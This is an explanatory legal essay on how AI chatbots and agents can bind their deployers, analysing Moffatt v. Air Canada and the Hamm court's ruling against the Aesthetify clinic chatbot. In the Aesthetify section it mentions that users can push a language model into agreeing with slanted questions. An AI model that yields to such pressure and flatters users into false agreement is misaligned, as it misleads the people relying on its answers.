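# When AI chatbots and agents create obligations their deployers did not intend

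## How statements and clicks come to bind people

Many companies now use AI chatbots to answer customers, and some people send AI agents to shop, book travel or open accounts for them. Other people act on what these systems write and click, which occasionally creates a debt or contract that neither the company nor the user intended. Judges and lawyers handle such cases with concepts much older than the software (contract, misrepresentation, authority and assent), and the outcome can depend heavily on which one applies.

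A single chatbot message can make it unclear whether a company owes a customer anything, and why. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website displayed a message about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The message, reproduced in the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), said that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, but the customer believed the message and paid full price. The airline might owe the discount because it had promised one, or compensation because its careless information had cost the customer money. It might also owe nothing in law but pay anyway to limit bad publicity.

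### The systems and the parties

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. Most recent ones run on a large language model, which learns from enormous quantities of text to produce plausible replies, though these are sometimes false. An AI agent uses a language model to operate other software, so it can also fill in forms or send payments. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe such agents as software that perceives the world, reasons, and acts autonomously on a user's instructions. In one of their hypothetical cases, a person types a request to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, and within an hour has a trip that is already paid for. An agent can click "I agree" without any human involvement at that point, whereas a chatbot's false statement has no effect until a person believes it.

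The deployer is the company or person who puts an AI system to work in dealings with others, and the counterparty is whoever receives the system's statement or click. Air Canada deployed its chatbot, and the bereaved customer was the counterparty. For the Bora Bora trip, the traveller is the deployer and the hotel is the counterparty. The word "user" is ambiguous because it can mean either the customer who types into an airline's chatbot or the traveller who sends an agent to buy something, and the system acts on behalf of only the traveller. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the system, and it may also be the deployer.

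### What "owing" consists of

The standard vocabulary for who owes what to whom comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, and he sorted them into pairs. Each pair describes the same legal relation between two people, once from each person's side.

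The familiar pair is claim and duty, which are two descriptions of one relation. If Air Canada has a duty to pay the customer $400, the customer has a claim against Air Canada for $400.

Power and liability are less familiar but matter more here. A power is the ability to change a legal relation. A liability is exposure to someone else's power. Hohfeld's example is a letter in which A offers to sell B a piece of land for $10,000. Once B has the letter, A does not yet owe B anything, but B can create a contract by posting an acceptance. B has this power, and A this liability, until A revokes the offer or it lapses. Hohfeld estimated that if the land is worth $15,000, B's power is worth about $5,000.

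Suppose the chatbot's message about refunds was an offer. The airline has no duty to refund anyone until a customer accepts, but a customer who buys a ticket on those terms puts the airline under a duty to grant the discount on any timely application. Hohfeld thought innkeepers were in much the same position towards the travelling public. An innkeeper owes a traveller nothing until the traveller asks for a room and tenders the price, and then the duty exists even if the innkeeper objects. If a chatbot repeated one mistaken offer to ten thousand visitors, each of them would have the power to bind the deployer, though the deployer would owe them nothing until they used it.

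(Hohfeld's "liability" is narrower than the everyday word. When a newspaper reports that a company is liable, it usually means that the company has to pay, which in Hohfeld's terms is a duty. He knew that lawyers used the word that way too. His remaining pairs cover the absence of these positions: someone with no duty to do a thing has a "privilege" of not doing it, and someone whom another person's power cannot reach has an "immunity".)

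Hohfeld also strictly separated facts from the legal relations they produce. The text in the chat window and the purchase are facts, not obligations. He called facts "operative" when they suffice, under the applicable legal rules, to create or end a legal relation. Identifying the airline's duty therefore requires a legal rule as well as the chat log, and different rules make different facts in the same log operative.

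### Normative powers

Hohfeld's account of power has the well-known fault of being too broad. On his definition, a person has a power whenever a change in legal relations depends on that person's will. But people change their legal relations in many ways that nobody would call exercising a power. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, takes two examples from the philosopher Joseph Raz: assaulting someone and moving house. Someone who moves house acquires a duty not to be a nuisance to their new neighbours, but not by declaring it.

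The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in a passage that Murphy quotes, wrote that people who promise use "specified procedures to change our own moral situation": they put themselves under obligations and give rights to others. Raz generalised the idea from law to morality and called it "normative power". On his account, an act exercises a normative power only if the reason for recognising its effect is that people ought to be able to bring about that effect when they want to. Signing a will meets this test because legislators give the signature its force so that people can decide where their property goes. Moving house also creates duties, but it doesn't meet the test, since the duties to new neighbours exist for the neighbours' sake and would be just as strong if no one ever wanted them.

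A normative power is the ability to change rights and duties by acting with the intention of changing them. Promising and consenting are the usual examples, and *The 'natural unintelligibility' of normative powers* (Lewinsohn, 2024) adds giving property away, waiving a claim and issuing an authoritative command. Lewinsohn also borrows examples from the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard of acts that create obligations without exercising a normative power, such as misleading another person. Someone who misleads another person must correct the mistake, even though they did not take on that duty by saying so.

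That bears directly on the refund. If Air Canada owes money because it promised a discount, its obligation is of the kind that people create by exercising a power. If it owes money because it misled a customer, the obligation is more like the house-mover's. (Whether a chatbot could exercise a power itself is a further question.)

The definition fits poorly when people enter contracts without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* notes that this sometimes happens, and criticises accounts that make intention a condition of every exercise of a legal power. Raz's earlier wording handles these cases better because it concerns types of act. People who sign contracts standardly do so in order to be bound, so a signature can count as an exercise of the power even when a particular signer had no such intention.

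Philosophers disagree about whether normative powers can exist without a social rule that confers them. Raz thought a moral power exists if it is desirable for people to have it. Murphy finds that inference extraordinary and undefended, and sides with Hume, who thought promises bind only because a useful convention of promising exists. Judges don't need to settle this dispute, because Murphy agrees with Raz that legal powers exist where legal rules create them, and contract law has many such rules.

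### Four routes from words to an obligation

The most familiar way to become legally bound is by contract. Justice Rowe restated the requirements in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ethiopian Orthodox Church of Canada v. Aga* (2021): an offer by one party, acceptance by the other, an intention to create a legal relationship, and consideration. Consideration is what each side gives in exchange. It is often money, but Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024) note in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* that it can also be an act, a promise, or a promise not to do something.

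Common-law judges assess the intention to be legally bound by how each party's conduct would appear to a reasonable person in the other's position, so the parties need not actually have that intention. In one of the Supreme Court of Canada's examples, friends who agree to go to the gym three times a week have no contract, because no reasonable observer would think they meant a judge to enforce the agreement. Similarly, the expelled churchgoers in *Aga* lost because joining a congregation that had written rules did not show, objectively, that anyone meant those rules to be legally binding.

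People can also meet the test when they think they are doing very little. A farmer in Saskatchewan received an offer for his flax by text message and replied with a thumbs-up emoji. The trial judge treated the emoji as acceptance and awarded the buyer about C$82,000, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the decision by two votes to one, according to *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada* on Eric Goldman's blog. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal, according to Lawson Lundell's *Next-Generation Contract Formation*. That refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning, which would also allow a click to accept an offer.

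When one side breaks a contract, a court tries to give the other side what it was promised. A judge may order the party that broke the contract to perform it or, far more often, to pay what performance would have been worth. For the refund, the remedy would be the discount or its value in money.

Promissory estoppel helps people who have relied on a promise that falls short of a contract, for instance because they gave nothing in exchange for it. Under the American version, as Helms and colleagues describe it, the claimant must show that there was an express promise, that the promisor should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, and that it did. A judge will then enforce the promise as far as necessary to avoid injustice, so the claimant may receive everything promised or only enough to cover losses from relying on it. English and Canadian judges have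 traditionally allowed this kind of estoppel mostly as a defence, so a customer there could not ordinarily sue on it alone.

Negligent misrepresentation requires no promise at all. It is a tort, a civil wrong independent of any contract, and its subject is careless false information. Rivers lists five things for the claimant to prove:

- the other side owed the claimant a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
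- it made the statement negligently;
- the claimant reasonably relied on the statement;
- the reliance caused the claimant loss.

Nothing on that list requires a company to intend to be bound, or even to appear to intend it. A company can incur this obligation while believing that it is only providing information.

Damages for misrepresentation put claimants where they would have stood if nobody had made the false statement, whereas damages for breach of contract put them where they would have stood if the promise had been kept. Suppose a ticket costs $1,000 and a chatbot wrongly says the customer can get a $400 refund. If the message was a contractual promise, the customer gets $400. If it was a misrepresentation, the judge has to consider what the customer would have done with accurate information. A customer who would have flown with a rival for $900 has lost $100. One who would have bought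 the same ticket anyway has lost nothing and has no claim. In practice, judges often measure the loss from a misrepresentation as the price paid less the market value at the time of sale. Depending on the market value they accept, the result can be close or equal to contract damages.

The last route is consumer-protection and unfair-competition law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive acts and practices in commerce, and the European Union has had a directive against unfair commercial practices since 2005. Details vary, but the complainant usually has to show that a business's statement was likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that would affect their decision to buy. The complainant is often a regulator, a competitor or a consumer association, and in many systems it need not show that any customer relied on the statement or lost money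 by it. The typical remedy is an order to stop. Some statutes add fines or refunds, but an order alone protects only future customers and does not compensate those already misled.

A single legal body may be able to order several of these remedies. Rivers notes that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the online small-claims body that heard the Air Canada dispute, can in suitable cases order a party to do something, stop doing something, or pay. So readers can tell little from a report that a company "lost" about what it now has to do.

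### Authority

Companies act through representatives, and a representative's words usually bind the company because the representative has authority. The relevant law is called agency, and it is not specific to AI agents. The American Law Institute's summary, which Desai and Riedl quote, describes a relationship in which one person, the agent, can affect the legal relations of another, the principal, while acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent has actual authority to do whatever the principal has authorised. Apparent authority rests on what the principal led others reasonably to believe, whatever the principal privately allowed. If a shop puts a clerk behind the counter and secretly forbids discounts, a customer may still be able to hold the shop to a discount the clerk offers, provided the shop gave customers good reason to think its clerks could grant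 one.

### Three senses of "bound"

In the Air Canada case, the tribunal awarded damages for a loss caused by negligent misrepresentation, which is different from enforcing a promise. News reports tend to confuse the two. The Washington Post's headline, cited by Business Law Today, was "Air Canada chatbot promised a discount. Now the airline has to pay it." The law firm Manatt wrote in *AI Gone Wild* that the airline "Has to Honor a Refund Policy Its Chatbot Fabricated". Even Helms and colleagues, who are careful elsewhere, write that the tribunal "enforced the chatbot's promise" and, in the same sentence, that it found negligent misrepresentation.

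A company is bound in the strictest sense when it is legally obliged to perform: it must deliver the car, or give the discount, because a contract or an estoppel requires it. It is bound in a weaker sense when it is liable for loss. Then it may keep its real refund policy and refuse the discount to everyone else, so long as it compensates the person whom its false statement harmed. (An order to stop fits neither description, since it can leave a company owing past customers nothing.)

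People sometimes call a company bound when they mean only that refusing to pay would look terrible. Bad publicity can get a customer paid faster than a tribunal can, but the payment reveals very little about the law. Owners also pay to keep their customers happy. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who honoured wrong prices quoted by his AI customer-service software. He may have had a legal duty to do so, or he may have preferred losing some money to losing buyers, and his honouring the quotes does not show which. Likewise, when a company refunds one customer after a week of bad headlines, no judge has ruled on anything, so another customer who got the same chatbot answer cannot cite the refund as a precedent.

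## Negligent misrepresentation: what Moffatt v. Air Canada decided

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot's reply gave the false 90-day rule, but the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where the airline correctly stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete.

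Moffatt booked a one-way flight to Toronto that day for $794.98 and, on 16 November, a one-way flight home for $845.38 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). They had phoned the airline on the 11th to ask how large the discount would be, and an employee said each flight would cost about $380. No evidence suggests that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 they sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference, though it said it provided a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture.

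Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 14 February 2024, tribunal member Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the words "negligent misrepresentation". Rivers inferred that claim from their statement that they had relied on the chatbot, and took the test for it from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Queen (D.J.) v. Cognos Inc* (1993). There, an accountant interviewed for a managerial job on a computer project, and nobody told him that head office had not yet approved the funding. He gave up a secure job in Calgary and moved to Ottawa. Within five months the company had cut the project back, and it later dismissed him. The Supreme Court restored his award of damages. Like the accountant, who complained about what happened at an interview before he had signed anything, Moffatt complained about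 a reply they read before buying a ticket.

Rivers dealt with the duty of care in one sentence. Air Canada was a service provider and Moffatt its customer, and a company in that position must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading. He dealt with falsity even more briefly, because the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own web page and the airline had already admitted this by email.

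Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", chatbots included. It did not explain why. The argument was odd because companies are ordinarily liable for what their employees carelessly tell customers in the course of the job, so it would have failed for a human clerk too. Rivers summarised it as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Reports of the case usually attribute this narrower argument to the airline, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) presents Rivers's words as the airline's own.

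In paragraph 27 of the decision, Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and answered it without any theory of what a chatbot is. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that it made no difference whether a customer got that information from a static page or a chatbot. He treated the chatbot as an interactive web page, not as an agent with authority to speak for the airline.

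The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the reasoning. Rivers found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", and he supported this by noting that Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt was entitled to believe the reply, but they do not identify anything the airline should have done and didn't. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regretted this gap and suggested that Air Canada might have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, then argued that the answer was inaccurate but not negligent. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which sorts AI-related losses for insurance purposes, offers a plausible but unproven guess that the airline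 was at fault for not tying the chatbot's output to its correct policy.

In practice, the tribunal inferred carelessness from a false statement and Air Canada's silence about how it came about. If other judges did that every time a chatbot was wrong, the tort would come close to liability without fault. A deployer that produced test records might get a different result, and Barry Sookman expects later cases to depend on such evidence.

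On reliance, Rivers accepted that Moffatt had believed the chatbot and found the belief reasonable, because a customer has no way of knowing that one section of a website is accurate and another is not. On loss, he accepted Moffatt's statement that they would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would pay full fare. Moffatt's conduct was consistent with this, since they had looked into bereavement fares before booking and had pursued the refund for months.

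Rivers framed the only issue as whether Air Canada had negligently misrepresented the procedure for claiming the fare and, if so, what the remedy was. He did not apply contract law, made no finding about offer, acceptance or consideration, and enforced no promise.

Limiting what a chatbot can do gives a company little protection against a claim like this. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* points out that Air Canada's chatbot took no action and "only spoke". A careless statement that someone reasonably acts on is enough for this tort.

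### The damages

The decision's calculation starts from the $380 that the airline's employee had mentioned on the phone. Air Canada was best placed to establish what the bereavement fare would have been but filed nothing on the point, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that the airline had no evidence of a different fare. Moffatt had treated $380 as the whole price of each flight and claimed about $880. Rivers thought that taxes and airport charges would have been added to the $380, which reduced the claim.

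| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Fare before charges and tax | $695.00 | $681.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 |
| Sales tax | $37.86 | $97.26 |
| Total paid | $794.98 | $845.38 |
| Total with a $380 fare, as the decision gives it | $474.23 | $505.25 |

He subtracted the reduced total from what Moffatt had paid and awarded $650.88. (Two sums in the decision are each off by $10. The fares paid add up to $1,640.36 and the first reduced fare to $464.23, which would make the award $670.88.) Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the order to $812.02. Air Canada wanted credit for its $200 coupon, but Moffatt said they had never accepted it, and the airline could not show that they had.

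### How a reliance remedy came to match the promise

Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement. But Moffatt received an amount within $20 of the discount the chatbot had described, and that discount is what a judge would have awarded for breach of a promise.

Rivers used the standard formula, the price paid less the market value at the time of the sale. Moffatt had bought two last-minute seats, and the obvious market value of each was the fare the airline was charging the public. On that view, Moffatt paid $695 for a $695 seat and lost nothing. Rivers instead took the $380 bereavement fare as the market value. But a bereavement fare is a concession to certain passengers, and Moffatt had not bought a ticket at that fare. Using it in the formula meant comparing what Moffatt paid with what the chatbot had led them to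 expect to pay, which is how contract damages are measured, whatever the claim is called.

His own finding about Moffatt's plans points to a different sum. Moffatt would not have gone at full fare, so without the false statement they would have stayed at home with $1,640.36 still in the bank. With it, they spent the money but did get the trip. Call the most they would have been willing to pay for that trip V. Their loss is then

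$1,640.36 − V.

V was less than $1,640.36, because Moffatt would not have gone at that price. It was at least about $760, because they went expecting to pay that much after the refund. The loss was therefore between almost nothing and about $880. If the trip was worth $1,300 to Moffatt, for instance, they lost about $340. The award falls in the upper part of the range, but Rivers made no finding about what the trip was worth to Moffatt. It is hard to see how anyone could have proved the value of getting to a grandmother's funeral.

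The figure has a better justification, which the decision does not contain. "Without the false statement" can mean that the chatbot displayed nothing about timing, or that it displayed the truth. According to *Businesses liable for AI chatbot mistakes*, from the Australian Computer Society, Air Canada's policy required customers to apply for the lower rate before they booked. Moffatt was looking for the bereavement rate and spoke to the airline about it by phone that day. With the right instructions, they would very probably have applied first and flown at the reduced fare, and in that case the false statement cost them exactly the discount. This fits their evidence that they would never have paid full price.

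Canadian judges have measured damages this way before. LawNow's *Negligent Misrepresentation in an Employment Contract* describes *Spinks v. Canada* (1996), in which an employee missed the chance to buy back credit for his earlier service in Australia because he was not properly advised on his first day at work. The Federal Court of Appeal measured his damages by the position he would have been in with proper advice. The employer had never promised him the benefit, but he recovered its value because it had been available to him and bad information had kept him from claiming it.

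If this explanation is right, the award matched the chatbot's reply only because Air Canada did offer a bereavement discount and the chatbot's one mistake was about when to ask for it. Suppose instead that a chatbot invents a 40% discount. Accurate information would not have got the customer that discount, because it did not exist. A customer who relied on the chatbot could recover whatever they lost by buying the ticket, which may be nothing, but would need a contract or an estoppel to claim the 40%. *Moffatt* is therefore weak support for the common belief that companies owe customers whatever their chatbots make up.

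The tribunal did not examine one fact that might have helped Moffatt. They first applied on 17 November, the day before their flight home, which was on a separate one-way ticket. The part of the airline's page that Rivers describes ruled out requests made after travel was complete. On that wording, the request for the return flight was not late, and that flight accounts for $340.13 of the difference. If the policy required an application before booking, the date does not matter, but nobody gave the tribunal the full policy.

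### What the tribunal did not have before it

The tribunal hears most small claims in the province up to $5,000, and its governing statute requires it to be quick, cheap and informal. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, without an oral hearing. An employee represented Air Canada. This need not suggest indifference, because lawyers generally do not represent parties at this tribunal, as Paul Daly pointed out in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024), an exchange on a mailing list for legal academics. Barry Allan wondered whether the airline had borrowed its argument from defamation cases in which judges held that Google was not responsible for automated search results. If so, the airline never told the tribunal. Steve Hedley, who started the thread, called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though Kelvin Low thought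 the answer to the separate-entity argument "must be correct".

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but only described the relevant part and did not file it. Rivers replied that a "sophisticated litigant" should know not to assert what a contract contains without producing it. He held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence, so he did not decide whether such a defence could work.

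Nor did the tribunal learn what kind of chatbot it was dealing with. In paragraph 14 Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about this, and he fell back on a general description of a chatbot as an automated system that answers a person's prompts. Many later writers filled the gap with a language model. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), for example, concedes that the technical details are not available but treats the chatbot as a system that retrieves documents and generates an answer from them, because its reply came with a supporting link. A scripted chatbot can display a link just as well. An Air Canada spokesperson later told National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, published by the Canadian Bar Association, that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The dates fit: OpenAI's launch announcement for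 ChatGPT, which *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists among its references, is from 30 November 2022, 19 days after Moffatt's conversation. (Language models existed before ChatGPT, so the date alone would prove little.)

*Moffatt* should not be called a language-model case, then, and the difference could affect two of the five elements, carelessness and reliance. Someone at the airline or a supplier presumably wrote or approved the sentence about 90 days, and it is easy to call a false sentence careless when a person wrote it. When a language model composes a false sentence that nobody wrote or saw, the claimant has to show carelessness in how the system was chosen, tested or supervised. On reliance, Barry Sookman asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system's advice when you know that such systems can be unreliable. Canadian judges have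 yet to rule on that question.

When a chatbot uses a language model, the model's provider is also a possible defendant. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told National Magazine that the big open question is whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and that reasoning does not extend to a software company the customer has never heard of.

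### Changing the facts

The decision does not settle what happens when a customer follows the link and reads the policy before booking. Rivers held only that customers need not cross-check a company's website. Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me*, a law firm's commentary, states that Moffatt did not look at the linked page, but the decision contains no finding either way. Thompson, in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, concludes that a company cannot correct a chatbot's false summary merely by linking to the real policy, which seems right as a reading of the case. But if a customer read both versions and believed the page, the chatbot did not mislead them and the claim fails. If they were left unsure, the reasonable thing was to ask, and Moffatt was on the phone to the airline that day. A judge might reject the claim or reduce the award for the customer's carelessness. The same reasoning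 would apply if the employee on the phone had told the customer the real rule.

A customer might also read the page after booking the outbound flight but before booking the return. The claim for the outbound flight would survive, but the one for the return flight would be much harder to make because the customer would by then know to apply first.

Air Canada has won at this tribunal with proper paperwork. WeirFoulds' *Transportation Notes* describes a dispute over its refusal to carry a disruptive passenger, in which the airline relied on a specific tariff rule and a report its staff wrote that day. If it had filed its tariff in Moffatt's case, much would have depended on what the clause said. A clause that only repeated the rule against late applications would not have helped much, since it would only have confirmed that the chatbot's reply was false. A clause excluding liability for what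 the airline's representatives tell customers would have been a real defence. Low guessed that it was an "entire agreement" clause, under which the written contract contains everything the parties agreed, and doubted that it would hold up against a consumer.

Two Supreme Court of Canada decisions from 1993 differ on whether a contract's terms limit a claim in tort. In *Cognos*, the accountant's employment contract allowed the company to reassign or dismiss him on a month's notice, but the Court held that his claim was independent of the contract and not limited by its terms. In *BG Checo International Ltd v British Columbia Hydro and Power Authority*, a contractor sued over land that nobody had finished clearing, a matter the contract itself covered, and the Court held that the tort claim remained subject to any exemptions in the contract. Moffatt's case looks more like the accountant's,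 because the chatbot's reply came before the purchase and was not one of the ticket's terms. It would be closer to the contractor's if the tariff had its own rules on bereavement refunds and on liability for mistakes about them. A website disclaimer would raise much the same problem, but Barry Sookman noted that Air Canada did not appear to rely on one.

Finally, a customer might ask the chatbot, get the same false answer and never book. The airline was just as careless, but the customer has no claim in negligence because they lost nothing, and none in contract because they accepted nothing. They could still have a loss without buying a ticket if they acted on the answer in some other way, for example by letting a rival's cheap fare expire because they expected Air Canada's to be cheaper still. That loss would be difficult to prove.

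### Since 2024

An Air Canada spokesperson told The Washington Post that the airline would comply with the decision (*Canada airline to pay customer after chatbot gave false information*), so the reasoning seems never to have come before a higher court. The tribunal's decisions do not bind judges, or even its other members. Lawyers in many countries have written about *Moffatt*, but no later ruling appears to follow or distinguish it, although small-claims decisions are easy to miss. German and Chinese courts have since dealt with chatbot statements under their own laws. Typical of the commentary is *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026), which calls the decision instructive but not binding in South Africa, suggests that judges there could well adopt its reasoning, and reports that no South African case has yet tested the point.

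In October 2025 the British Columbia Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, ruled that claims over delays, cancellations and denied boarding belonged to the federal transport regulator, not the tribunal. The province's Court of Appeal disagreed on 26 August 2026, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *BC Court of Appeal Decision on the CRT's Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes*. That appeal concerned standardised compensation for disrupted flights, which passengers claim under their contracts (Singh, 2026, *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*). Moffatt's flights left as booked, and Moffatt complained about what the airline had told them before they paid.

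## Attribution: when a chatbot's statement counts as the deployer's own

Air Canada never explained why it should not answer for its chatbot, and Rivers rejected the idea by treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Defendants in Germany and China have since argued the point better, without suggesting that a chatbot is a separate legal entity. Their argument, the autonomy defence, has three premises:

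1. The AI system chose the words.
2. No human being willed those words.
3. A statement is a company's own only if some human being willed it on the company's behalf.

If all three premises are true, the words are nobody's statement. The conclusion does not follow without the third premise, which is easy to overlook because it is about law while the other two are about technology.

Even a sound version of this defence would have a limited effect. Attribution means treating a system's output as the statement or act of a particular person or company. But people sometimes owe compensation for things that were not their acts. A dog's owner, for example, may have to compensate a visitor the dog bites. Likewise, a company might show that a chatbot's sentence was not its own statement and still owe damages because it set the chatbot up carelessly.

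### The clinic's invented specialists

Aesthetify, a company based in Recklinghausen, Germany, offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Neither is a *Facharzt*, a doctor who has completed recognised specialist training and passed the examination. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot answered that they were. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. All three answers ended by asking whether the visitor would like to book an appointment.

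A week later a consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, demanded €260 in costs and a signed undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it altered. A new instruction in its prompt, the standing text a language model receives with each question, required neutral answers to any question containing the word "Facharzt", and a keyword filter then removed the word from the model's output. The company admitted that the original answers had been false and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it did not sign the undertaking or pay the costs.

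The association sued under unfair-competition law. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to pay the €260 and to stop describing its directors in these ways, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach (case 4 UKl 3/25). The repair had not ended the dispute because German judges normally presume that a violation may recur until the business signs an undertaking that carries a penalty for repeating it. No patient was a party to the case or received any money.

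Aesthetify made almost exactly the autonomy defence described above. It argued that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, with no human decision behind them. It added that nobody could tell whether the answers resulted from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these. The company also said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claim about the directors.

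The judges assumed, without needing to decide, that the chatbot was as autonomous as the company claimed, and they conceded that nobody could trace its individual answers to a human decision. But they rejected the third premise. The statute prohibits misleading "commercial acts", which it defines as conduct that benefits a business and is connected with its sales. German judges read "conduct" broadly enough to include the use of technical means. It is therefore enough that a company decided to use the system in that particular configuration and had sufficient influence over it, even if it did not intend each sentence.

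The judges called this influence *Steuerungsgewalt*, or steering power. Their main evidence for it was that Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with a prompt instruction and a filter, so it could determine how the chatbot communicated with the public. The chatbot was only a technical means by which the company addressed potential patients.

The repair is good evidence of control but much weaker evidence of fault. It shows that the company could suppress a particular falsehood after someone had pointed it out, but not that it could have listed in advance every falsehood the chatbot might produce. A filter that deletes one word also gives no control over wrong answers about prices or side effects. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence draws a similar line. It excludes later repairs as proof of negligence but allows them as proof of control, or of the feasibility of precautions,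 when the defendant disputes those things. Under German law, an order to stop does not require fault, so the judges needed to find only control.

### Sentences nobody wrote

The Hamm judges relied most on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers to a series of questions. No person takes part in producing the individual document, but the Federal Court treated its production as the activity of the company behind the software. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the document generator used blocks of text that people had written and stored, and that the chatbot perhaps did not. They considered this difference irrelevant because both programs handled each request without human involvement and drew on material supplied to them.

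That seems too quick. When software combines prepared passages, someone at the company has written or approved every passage, and only the combination is automatic. Nobody at Aesthetify had written that the directors were specialists. The comparison does establish that automation at the moment of answering is no obstacle to attribution, which disposes of much of the defence. But it does not establish that a company makes a statement when no human being has ever composed the sentence. For that, the judgment depends on steering power and on the company's decision to deploy the chatbot. (The 2021 case also arose under a different statute, on who may provide legal services, and the software company won it on other grounds.)

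Aesthetify also invoked rules that limit a business's responsibility for other people's wrongdoing. Under one such rule, the operator of an online marketplace only has to take feasible and reasonable precautions against unlawful conduct by its sellers. The judges replied that these rules apply only where there is a third party and that a chatbot is not one, so the company had committed the violation itself.

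The Hamm judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under those rules. People considering a cosmetic procedure obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company itself advertised the specialist qualifications of other current and former doctors. A conscientious health care business, held to especially strict standards, would have expected the question. It would also have expected that the chatbot might hallucinate, meaning produce a fluent but false answer, and could easily have prevented this before launch. The judges thus identified what Aesthetify should have done differently, which Rivers never did for Air Canada, although their result did not depend on it.

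They left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question, because they found nothing slanted or suggestive in the questions put to this chatbot. The second question was arguably suggestive, since it asked what specialist title the two men held and so presupposed that they had one, but the chatbot had already said they did. This possible exception could matter a great deal in later cases, because users can often push a language model into agreeing with them, and a deployer has far less control over a conversation that someone is trying to derail.

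### Does the public know that AI errs?

Lastly, Aesthetify argued that the false answers could not have influenced anyone's decision, because consumers know that chatbots make mistakes and would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were accurate.

The judges answered that no such general experience exists. In their view, many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer errors than people. They added that the company would surely not have chosen to communicate with potential customers through a chatbot if those customers distrusted chatbots.

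The judges cited no survey for their view of what consumers believe, and public attitudes may change as people experience more AI errors. Their point about the company's own choice is stronger but not conclusive, because a business might install an unreliable chatbot simply to save on staff. In this case the chatbot followed its false answers with an invitation to book, so the company had a weak argument that customers would not act on them.

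The argument was also harder to win because an unfair-competition claim does not depend on what any particular patient believed. In a negligence case like Moffatt's, a customer who knew the chatbot was wrong would lose.

The Hamm judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) both described the judgment as not yet final in June 2026. No public report appears to show whether Aesthetify has appealed. The ordinary deadline is one month after the losing side receives the full written judgment, so by December 2026 the ruling has most likely either become final or been appealed.

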